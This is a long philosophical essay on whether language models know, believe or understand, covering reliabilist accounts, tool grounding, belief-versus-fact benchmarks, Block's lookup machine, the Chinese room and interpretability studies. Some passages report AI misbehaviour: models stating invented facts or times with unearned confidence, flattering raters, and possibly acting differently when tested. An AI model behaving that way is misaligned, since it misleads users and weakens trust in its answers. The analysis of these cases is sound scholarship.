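Suppose a model's training text ends in January, when Silva is the mayor of a small town, and she stands for re-election in June. If she loses, the model will still name her as mayor in July and be wrong. If she wins by a few votes, the same answer will be true, but it won't be sensitive, because the model would have given it even if she had lost, or safe, because she could easily have lost. The model's answer that Paris is the capital of France isn't sensitive either, since the model would miss a change of capital made after January, but it is safe because no such change was likely. On this account, a model without current information can know many stable facts, but changes in the world can cost it some of that knowledge even if the model itself stays the same.

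With a search tool, the model finds the town's website and reports that Silva is mayor. If she had lost, the website would have listed the winner and the model would have reported that name, so its answer meets all the conditions. But *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) lists ways this connection can fail unnoticed, such as an out-of-date index or a passage that matches the question's wording but not its content. If the search had returned a page from Silva's first term, the model would have had a source and a true answer, but like Smith, it would have been right by luck.

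A third case is the invented citation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, made up "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". If Kalai had happened to choose that title, the answer would have been true, but GPT-4o would have given it whatever he had called his dissertation. A model that had learned the real title from its training text could answer just as fluently, and on most of these accounts it would know the title, because a different title would have led to different training text and a different answer.

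If a model answers "cobalt" in 97 of 100 samples, its answer is stable. A spinner weighted to land on "cobalt" 97% of the time would be just as stable, but it would still land on "cobalt" if someone asked which element comes two places after iron, which is nickel. An experimenter therefore has to ask about other elements and see whether the model's answers change as they should. If they do, the model has a reliable method that occasionally gives a wrong answer. The definition of safety doesn't specify whether a 3% error rate is low enough, and even a low rate may not be enough for knowledge. Someone who holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery will almost certainly lose, yet many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw.

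### Mathematical truths

Nozick's first condition doesn't help with mathematics. The product of 131 and 137 is 17,947 in every possible situation, so on the standard logic of such conditionals, any statement that begins "if 131 × 137 were not 17,947" is automatically true. Someone who drew the number from a hat and believed it was the product would therefore meet the condition. Her belief would also be safe in the simplest sense, because a belief in something that has to be true cannot be wrong.

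Someone who gets a product right by drawing numbers from a hat doesn't know the answer, because her method could easily have given a false answer to this or a similar question, whereas careful long multiplication could not. The same test applies to a language model. If it multiplies other three-digit numbers correctly, its answer of 17,947 for 131 × 137 is a better candidate for knowledge than if it had merely seen that one product.

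A proof checker makes an unreliable method safe. Suppose a model writes 50 attempted proofs and 49 contain a mistake. The checker rejects those 49 and accepts the other. If the model outputs only what the checker accepts, its output will rarely be wrong, as long as the formal statement means what people take it to mean. The formal proofs of 2026 can therefore support knowledge even if the models that found them produced many failed attempts. This safety comes from the model and the checker together, so the model's next argument is no safer than the model itself if nothing checks it.

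### Can a model have justification?

A defender of the traditional analysis could say that reliability isn't enough and that a knower needs evidence. On this view a language model cannot know anything, because it has no senses to gather evidence with. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that chatbots have minds, reply that models often have ordinary evidence. If you tell ChatGPT the colour of your car and then ask what it is, its evidence is what you told it. If you ask whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it can cite the band's abrasive sound, its lyrics and the groups it inspired. As with any stated reasons, these may not be what produced the answer.

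It is harder to say what evidence a model has that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the evidence is the model's own disposition to continue a sentence about the capital with "Ulaanbaatar". They compare this to a native speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical, which she can rely on because of her long exposure to the language, even if she can't name the rule. They leave open whether the differences between her learning and a model's training matter, and allow that models may have evidence only in an extended sense. They reject the idea that the model is relying on testimony from its training text, because the network didn't understand English while it was being trained, and the finished model rejects some claims that were in the text and accepts others that were not.

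The comparison is less helpful for geography than for grammar. What is grammatical in English depends on how people use English, so someone exposed to that use is exposed to the facts themselves. But writing that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia doesn't make it the capital. GPT-4o was also disposed to continue its answer with an invented dissertation title. If such dispositions are evidence only on subjects where they usually lead to true answers, the case for knowledge rests mostly on their reliability, and a reliabilist can credit the model with knowledge without calling the disposition evidence.

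### Inherited and live correction

Reynolds asks how the facts can correct a system's output, rather than what knowledge is. He applies this question to an "arrangement", his term for a model together with the prompts, records, tools and reviewers active in a particular task. An output is answerable to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

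A model inherits some of this answerability from its training text. Over time, doctors compared thermometer readings with how patients felt, calibrated the thermometers and revised their estimates of normal body temperature. A model trained on what they wrote inherits the results of those corrections. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability, and it requires more than training on human text. If propagandists revised their work to make it more persuasive rather than more accurate, a model trained on it inherits the results of those revisions.

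Live answerability requires a route by which a new mismatch can affect the current output. Silva's defeat in June has no such route into a model trained in January, but it can reach the model through search. Corrective control is more demanding still, because the arrangement must be able to find and repair the error. Reynolds gives five requirements, which a model that writes and tests a program can illustrate:

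- Target access: the model runs the program, so the program's actual behaviour reaches the arrangement.
- Detectability: a test fails when the result is wrong.
- Independence: the test doesn't repeat the program's mistake, as it might if the model wrote both from the same misunderstanding.
- Attribution: the error message is specific enough to guide a repair.
- Effective uptake: the model can change the program in time.

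All five have to work together. A thermometer whose monitor correctly reports every fault still lacks corrective control if everyone ignores the reports.

This is not an account of knowledge, and Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, for any patterned support for getting things right. A model with no live routes may still know that Paris is the capital of France if safety is enough for knowledge. The value of his account is that it predicts which additions should help with which tasks:

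| Addition | What it supplies | Where it should help most | Where it should help little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Current records | Recent or obscure facts that someone has recorded | Questions that need a new measurement or experiment |
| Running code | Results of calculations and tests | Arithmetic and programming | Facts that the program has no access to |
| Self-consistency | Agreement among several of the model's own answers | Occasional slips in reasoning | Mistakes that all the answers share |
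| Image input | Something to look at | Recognising objects | Precise measurement |

Self-consistency means sampling several answers and choosing the most common. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But if every sample relies on the same January text, all five will name the wrong mayor, and voting won't correct the error.

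Reynolds has not yet tested these predictions on real systems. He proposes giving models two kinds of medical question, some answerable from published guidelines and others requiring a new measurement from the patient. Search should mainly help with the first kind, and a measuring tool with the second. If search helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction. He accepts that the expected result would not establish his account, because a simpler theory, that each tool helps where it supplies the information the question needs, also predicts it. His account would have to predict the results of new combinations of tools and tasks better than that theory does.

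A second proposed test compares checkers that are equally accurate but differ in how often they repeat the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and so does each of two checkers. The first checker shares 80 of the model's mistakes and the second shares 10. If someone reliably looks up every answer on which model and checker disagree, 80 mistakes will remain with the first checker and 10 with the second, though the second requires 180 look-ups instead of 40. If the model adopts the checker's answer instead, 100 mistakes will remain with either checker. The experiment's result will therefore depend on how disagreements are handled, and a more independent checker will help only if they are handled well.

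### Indifference to truth

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means speech produced without caring what the truth is. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. On their view, ChatGPT is built to produce convincing text without regard for whether it is true, so its output is bullshit even when it is accurate.

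DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that training on human preferences leads models to sound confident when they don't know, because people rate confident, complete answers above admissions of ignorance. In October 2024, a commercial chatbot without access to a clock told a user that it was 3:47 pm in Tokyo, and didn't admit that it couldn't know the time until the user challenged it. DeVilling adds that a model can mislead people even if its internal confidence is accurate. If it is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, its confidence is calibrated. But if it states all 50 without qualification, readers can't tell that they should doubt any of them.

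Reynolds replies that the problem is the chatbot's lack of access to the facts, not its attitude. If it were connected to a clock, it could give the right time without "caring" any more than before. This explains why the chatbot couldn't get the time right, but not why it named a time instead of saying that it didn't know. DeVilling explains that better.

Cappelen and Dever deny that models are indifferent to truth. Evolution gave hearts the aim of pumping blood by preserving hearts that did so, and they argue that training can likewise give a model aims by preserving weights that score well. Since most people who wrote the training text were trying to say something true, they conclude that a model trained to resemble that text acquires truth as an aim. Emma Borg objects that models produce plausible falsehoods alongside truths and then invent evidence for them, which suggests that their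 standard is plausibility. Cappelen and Dever answer that people also talk nonsense and defend it. That is fair, but their comparison with evolution counts against them, because text prediction also rewards popular mistakes, such as the one about the Great Wall of China. The aim it preserves would therefore seem to be matching the text.

Post-training can change a model's aim, depending on whether it rewards accuracy or approval. Reynolds says a flattering chatbot accurately tracks the wrong target, its raters' approval. But truth still has some influence on the reward when people rate answers, because a rater who knows the answer will often mark down a wrong one, so DeVilling goes too far in saying it has none. Even a model trained for accuracy has no live connection to events after its training.

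Whether indifference to truth would prevent a model from knowing things depends on the account of knowledge. A reliabilist could say that a model knows many things without caring about the truth, just as a thermometer can be reliable without caring about the temperature. Linda Zagzebski holds that knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue, which aim at truth. If Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that models are indifferent to truth, a model cannot know anything in her sense.

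### How machine-learning researchers define knowledge

Machine-learning researchers usually set a lower standard. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace a common test to a 2019 paper that credited a model with knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". A model can pass and then answer "Hamburg" when the wording changes. Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, what they thought of five definitions:

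| Knowledge is… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that cannot be analysed | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief reached through intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

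Asked whether language models know things now, 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists said yes.

Whether a model knows something can depend on how we define knowledge. The small model Llama-3-8B said that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't know platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a belief to be consistent with everything else the model believes. The model does know it if knowledge only requires a correct justification, which it gave when they asked it to explain step by step. The consistency requirement seems too strict, since many people would give the same three answers and we would still say they know that platypuses are mammals.

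Single answers are a poor measure because they vary with wording and chance. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead measure knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

For the capital of France, the correct answers might be "Paris" and "the city of Paris" and the incorrect ones "London", "Lyon" and "New York", which makes six pairs. If the model ranks "London" above "the city of Paris" but ranks the other five pairs correctly, K is 5/6, or about 0.83.

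The researchers calculated K for three small models on about 1,700 questions, such as who someone's spouse was or which company made a product. They scored answers using either the model's output probabilities or a probe trained to recognise correct answers. K was on average 40% higher with the probe (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

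This resembles recognising a name that you can't recall. The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions of the same kinds, so part of the gap may come from that training rather than from anything the model already had. A high K can also come from good guessing, for example if a model ranks French names higher when asked about a French person's spouse. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing facts that are hard to guess, but their measure still doesn't test whether the model would have ranked the answers differently if the fact had been different.

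### Telling belief from knowledge

A model could know a great deal and still handle the concepts of belief and knowledge badly. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions that tests how well models distinguish beliefs, knowledge and facts. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user says he believes that people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that the claim is a myth instead of answering "10%".

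Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study of 24 models. Those released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For beliefs attributed to a third person, such as "Mary believes that…", the drop was only 1.6%. The same models correctly judged about 91% of both true and false statements, so they could usually tell which of the users' beliefs were false.

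In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), Nguyen and Salim repeated one of the tasks with 10 models and 18 wordings. A typical question was "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is always yes. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher when X was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt" it reversed, and accuracy was 14 points higher when X was false.

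Nguyen and Salim think the models mistakenly check whether a claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. In a sample of the models' chains of thought about false claims, those that checked the fact led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar wordings, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could evidently do much of the task once the prompt made the question clear.

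A model that answers "no" because X is a myth may know that it is a myth and have applied that knowledge to the wrong question, so these failures are not evidence that the models lack knowledge of X. A perfect score would not show that a model knew anything about brains either, since "yes" is the right answer whatever X is. Nguyen and Salim tested only models with public weights, in single exchanges, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

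## Should behaviour or inner mechanism decide?

Two systems can give the same answers but work very differently inside. If one of them reasons, believes or knows something by a behavioural criterion, so does the other, but by a mechanistic criterion only one of them might.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known example. Block was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Suppose programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass any one-hour test without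 working anything out. Block concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not just on the behaviour itself.

Nobody could build this machine. If a speaker has ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sensible 100-word conversations, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a view about what intelligence is. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to pass the test, but a weak one to someone who treats conversation as evidence of intelligence, since nobody will ever talk to such a machine.

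Language models have far too few weights to be tables of this kind, but they do memorise some text. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who measured how much small changes to different weights raised a model's average error over many texts. Changing weights that the model uses for many purposes raises the average sharply, while changing weights that it uses only for one memorised passage hardly affects it. When the researchers removed the components that hardly affected the average, the model lost much of its ability to recite passages and answer factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. Block's machine is therefore a fair picture of only part of what a model does.

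### The Chinese room

John Searle argued in 1980 that running the right program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows only English, alone in a room with English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the instructions he writes answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his wider conclusion that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can only simulate. If Searle is right, no circuit researchers find in a language model could show that the model understands anything, because a circuit is only part of a program.

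The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six standard replies to Searle. According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system, and it is the system that understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But his head might then contain two systems, since he couldn't say what he had just written if asked in English, yet would produce a sensible answer if asked in Chinese.

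The robot reply connects the room to cameras and limbs. Searle thought this would only give the man more symbols to handle. The brain simulator reply proposes a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle said the program would copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce a mind. This is his least convincing answer, because he doesn't say what neurons contribute apart from the pattern.

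The other minds reply holds that we judge whether people understand by what they say and do, so we should judge machines the same way. Searle objected that his question was what understanding is, not how we detect it. The distinction is fair, but anyone deciding whether a particular chatbot understands still needs a way to detect understanding.

### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever start with something that they think anyone can observe. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands your question and answers it. They then add some general connections:

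- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
- Anything that knows things believes them.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, so it has intentions and goals.
- Anything that chooses actions and answers to suit its goals can reason.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They offer these connections as good evidence, not as definitions. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, you can reasonably conclude he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be in the same position. Similarly, they argue that the mere possibility of Block's machine or the Chinese room doesn't weaken the evidence from ChatGPT's answers. A critic would have to identify what those systems lack and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

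One objection is that people speak loosely when they say ChatGPT answers them. Cappelen and Dever reply that people quickly take back loose talk. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry will admit, if asked, that she only means the ice machine is broken. Someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did. But she would also insist that a map told her the way, and maps have no beliefs. So people can mean "told" literally without implying that the source believes what it tells them.

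The word "answers" is similarly ambiguous. A calculator answers "What is 17 times 24?" in the sense that it reliably displays 408. We can observe that ChatGPT answers questions in this sense, but it doesn't follow that it believes anything. In a fuller sense, to answer is to assert something you take to be true. Answering in this sense implies belief, but critics dispute that ChatGPT does it. Cappelen and Dever say that a long run of correct answers would look like a fluke without knowledge behind it, but a calculator's correct answers aren't flukes, and its circuits explain them completely.

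Their argument is more persuasive when it draws on the full range of a model's behaviour. A calculator only displays 408, but a model that says Madrid is the capital of Spain can also use that fact to plan a trip or correct an essay, and a single belief would explain all of this. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one credence predicts many of a model's decisions is evidence of the same kind. An answer alone is therefore weak evidence that a model believes something, but the inference is reasonable when the same content guides many different activities.

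Cappelen and Dever also trust our ability to recognise minds, and would put its accuracy at well over 99%. They point out that people soon saw through the early chatbot ELIZA. But we built this record mostly with people, animals and appliances, and it may not carry over to a system that learned to talk by imitating an enormous amount of human writing. They note that we also recognise minds in fictional creatures with very strange bodies, but attributing minds readily doesn't show that we attribute them accurately.

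Cappelen and Dever argue that anyone who insists on explaining AI only by low-level facts needs a special reason, since economists explain what people buy by their beliefs and desires without mentioning neurons. They also argue that finding a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. Suppose a speaker's brain contains the rules of grammar but uses them only in quiet moments, to correct the shortcuts that produce her sentences. A scientist who examined her brain while she spoke would find only shortcuts, yet Cappelen and Dever say she is following the rules, so finding the mechanism isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because researchers may find a unit that responds most strongly to an image that looks to them like a dog's snout, but the unit represents snouts only if something about the system makes it do so.

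The grammar example shows that researchers can look for a mechanism at the wrong time, not that mechanisms don't matter. The speaker follows the rules because something corrects her shortcuts, and a longer study could find it. Interventions also show what a unit does in the system, rather than just giving it a label. Cappelen and Dever accept that their evidence can be outweighed, and that someone who has memorised the answers can answer correctly without reasoning. Whether a model has memorised an answer is a low-level fact, so such facts can undercut the inference in a particular case, even though the mere fact that a model runs on arithmetic cannot.

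### Reading attitudes from the inside

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers look inside AI systems for propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards a claim, such as believing, wanting or supposing that it is hot outside. Researchers need to find the whole claim, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be part of "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to find the system's attitude towards the claim, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war.

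The project has a precedent in 1970s philosophy. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from his behaviour, and David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the stranger. With an AI system, researchers can obtain most of the equivalent facts, including its weights, activations and training history. Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log might be infinite, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log would therefore have to be limited to attitudes that are active or important.

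Chalmers gives an example of working out what a state represents from how the system uses it. In 2022 Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", which removed the answer, and then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. Certain activations in a middle layer were especially important. Researchers can adjust that layer so that the model says "Rome", and the altered model will also advise people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the change is fragile, since the altered model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

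This method handles one claim at a time, which researchers have to choose in advance. In 2024, Feng and colleagues developed a somewhat more open-ended method. Their probes find the names and countries that a model is representing, then detect which are bound together, so researchers can read off that Greg lives in Italy without a separate probe for that claim. Chalmers finds this suggestive but still highly regimented. Most existing methods also look for something like belief, and it isn't clear how to extend them to goals.

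Beckmann and Queloz use mechanistic evidence to ask what a model understands. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three levels:

- In conceptual understanding, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it, and that reached its strongest activation only for that bridge. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said that it was the bridge.
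- In state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects concepts into facts and may update them as things change. The Othello network keeps track of the board in this way. Simple probes failed when researchers looked for black and white discs, but succeeded when they looked for discs belonging to the player whose turn it was and discs belonging to the opponent.
- In principled understanding, a model has one procedure that covers many facts, as when a small network stops memorising sums and learns to add by rotating angles.

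Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model uses such mechanisms alongside much cruder ones. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway favours sports in general and another connects Jordan to basketball. Near the end of a game, the Othello network seems to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are then enough. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success on tests cannot show whether a model is relying on a unifying principle or on many shortcuts.

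### Belief, acceptance and fragments

Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede think that research on models' minds should start with behaviour. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (May 2026), they argue that researchers too easily find in a model the concepts they bring to it. They cite the Othello probes, whose results depended on whether the researchers thought of the pieces as black and white or as mine and yours.

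Their main objection is that probes cannot tell belief from acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes acceptance as treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. A lawyer might accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, even if she has no idea whether he is. Her acceptance guides what she says and has to fit with the rest of her case, so it could pass much the same tests as a belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. After the trial, the lawyer may stop treating her client as innocent without having learned anything new.

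Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about fragmented beliefs, which a person can use in some contexts but not others. For example, most people immediately agree that "dreamt" ends in "mt", but they struggle to think of an English word with that ending. A probe that finds the information during one task doesn't show whether the model can use it in another.

Friedman and Duede propose treating a model's conversation as its environment and varying four parts of it: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and what has already happened in the conversation. Researchers would then observe what the model writes and how it uses its tools. The tests should be severe, meaning that a system without the ability in question would almost certainly fail them. As an example, they describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views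 on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about the subject, their stated views had often shifted, and their choices shifted too. Friedman and Duede point out that this result is useful whether or not the models have beliefs.

Their objection is a good one against a probe used in only one context. But researchers can also record activations while they vary the evidence and the stakes, which helps them interpret the model's behaviour. Suppose a model stops recommending a bridge when lives depend on the route, although it has received no new information about the bridge. It may now represent the bridge as less safe, or it may just require stronger evidence before recommending it. If the state that normally guides its answers about the bridge hasn't changed, the second explanation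 is better.

Examining mechanisms can also help researchers distinguish systems that have behaved alike on every test so far. Suppose two programs correctly answer every addition problem with a sum of up to 1,000, and nobody tests larger sums. The first adds digit by digit and carries. The second uses only the sum's remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, which are enough to identify any sum in that range. Anyone who examines the second program can predict that it will answer 0 for 500 + 501, because 1,001, like 0, is divisible by all three numbers.

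Friedman and Duede could rightly reply that asking for 500 + 501 is itself a behavioural test, and larger numbers are an obvious thing to try. But in open-ended conversation it is much harder to guess which untested case will expose a shortcut, and looking inside the model can help researchers choose. A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which Friedman and Duede acknowledge is a problem for their approach. They would keep mechanistic research, but in a supporting role.

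### How we judge people and animals

With people and animals, behaviour usually comes first. Friedman and Duede borrow two examples from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues. In the first, someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never discover that flight exists. The second concerns fish that find objects in the dark with weak electric fields. To study how these fish avoid jamming one another's fields, scientists had applied signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such signals come mainly from other fish, while signals from prey reach only a small part of the body. When they applied these localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

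Evidence about inner mechanism sometimes corrects a conclusion drawn from behaviour. In 2006 researchers scanned the brain of a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, whose behaviour had given no sign that she understood anything. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers given the same instruction. But the researchers could interpret the scan only because they already knew what such activity looked like in people who could speak and move, so the correction also depended on behaviour.

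We can learn a lot about a person's mind from a short conversation because we know people have similar brains and develop in similar ways. A student who explains a proof well probably understands it, because few people could memorise enough to fake such explanations across a whole course. A language model can memorise far more, and its training directly rewards it for writing what a person would write, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Researchers can also examine and alter a model's internal states much more freely than a person's, so it makes sense to give mechanism a larger role.

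### Mixed criteria

One compromise is to use behaviour to decide what needs explaining and mechanism to choose between the explanations. For example, tests show that models are biased towards believable conclusions, and the circuit for syllogisms suggests that one cause is interference from their knowledge of the world. This approach is sensible, but it cannot settle every dispute about reasoning. Two people could agree about how the circuit works and still disagree about whether it is reasoning, because only one of them thinks reasoning requires a strict logical rule.

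The standard could also depend on why we are asking. To predict a model's behaviour in familiar situations, we don't need to know whether it believes a claim or merely accepts it, as long as it keeps acting on the claim. But to decide whether to trust its answers, we have to consider cases that nobody has tested. Beckmann and Queloz think mechanism matters for those cases, because a model that may use shortcuts in place of its good procedures deserves less trust than a person with the same test scores.

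Moral concern raises a different question, whether anything can go well or badly for the model. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if a model has goals, people may be able to harm it by frustrating them, while others think moral concern requires the capacity to feel. A model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence that it has any, since its training text is full of people describing theirs. Mechanistic evidence is of limited use because scientists don't agree on which mechanisms produce feelings.

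Using different standards for different purposes is reasonable as long as nobody switches between them without noticing. A company might show that it can predict its chatbot's answers by attributing beliefs to the chatbot, but that would not show that those beliefs are reliable or that deleting the chatbot wrongs it.

Chalmers suspects that part of the dispute is verbal. He thinks that several notions are close to what we call belief, and that the question of which one is really belief may have no substantial answer. Researchers could instead define new categories that suit AI systems. We can say, for instance, that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70 without claiming that it has a mind. Chalmers recognises that new categories would not remove every disagreement, because which systems fall under each category is often a factual question. And if moral concern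 depends on one notion and not another, the choice between them is not merely verbal.

### Does the altered model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome?

The altered GPT-J says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and gives travel advice to match, but it doesn't name the tower when the prompt starts from Rome. Different criteria lead to different verdicts on whether it has a false belief:

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
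|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and Dever's inference from answers | Probably yes | It answers the question and uses the answer in its advice, though its failure in the other direction counts against this |
| Friedman and Duede's behavioural tests | Undecided | Nobody has varied the evidence and the stakes enough to rule out acceptance or a fragment |
| Chalmers's thought log | Partly | A known change inside the model produces the answers, but the resulting representation is not robust |
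| Searle's biological requirement | No | Changing a program cannot give it a belief |
| Prediction of its travel advice | Yes, for this purpose | Attributing the belief predicts what it will say to tourists |
| Trust in what it says about Rome | Not a belief to rely on | Its answers are false, and they vary with the direction of the question |

Further experiments could change some of these verdicts, though not Searle's. If the altered model also left the tower out when it listed the sights of Paris, and went back to saying "Paris" after reading a reliable guidebook, there would be a stronger case that it held a belief. If it kept saying "Rome" whatever it read, the change would look more like a new entry in a table.
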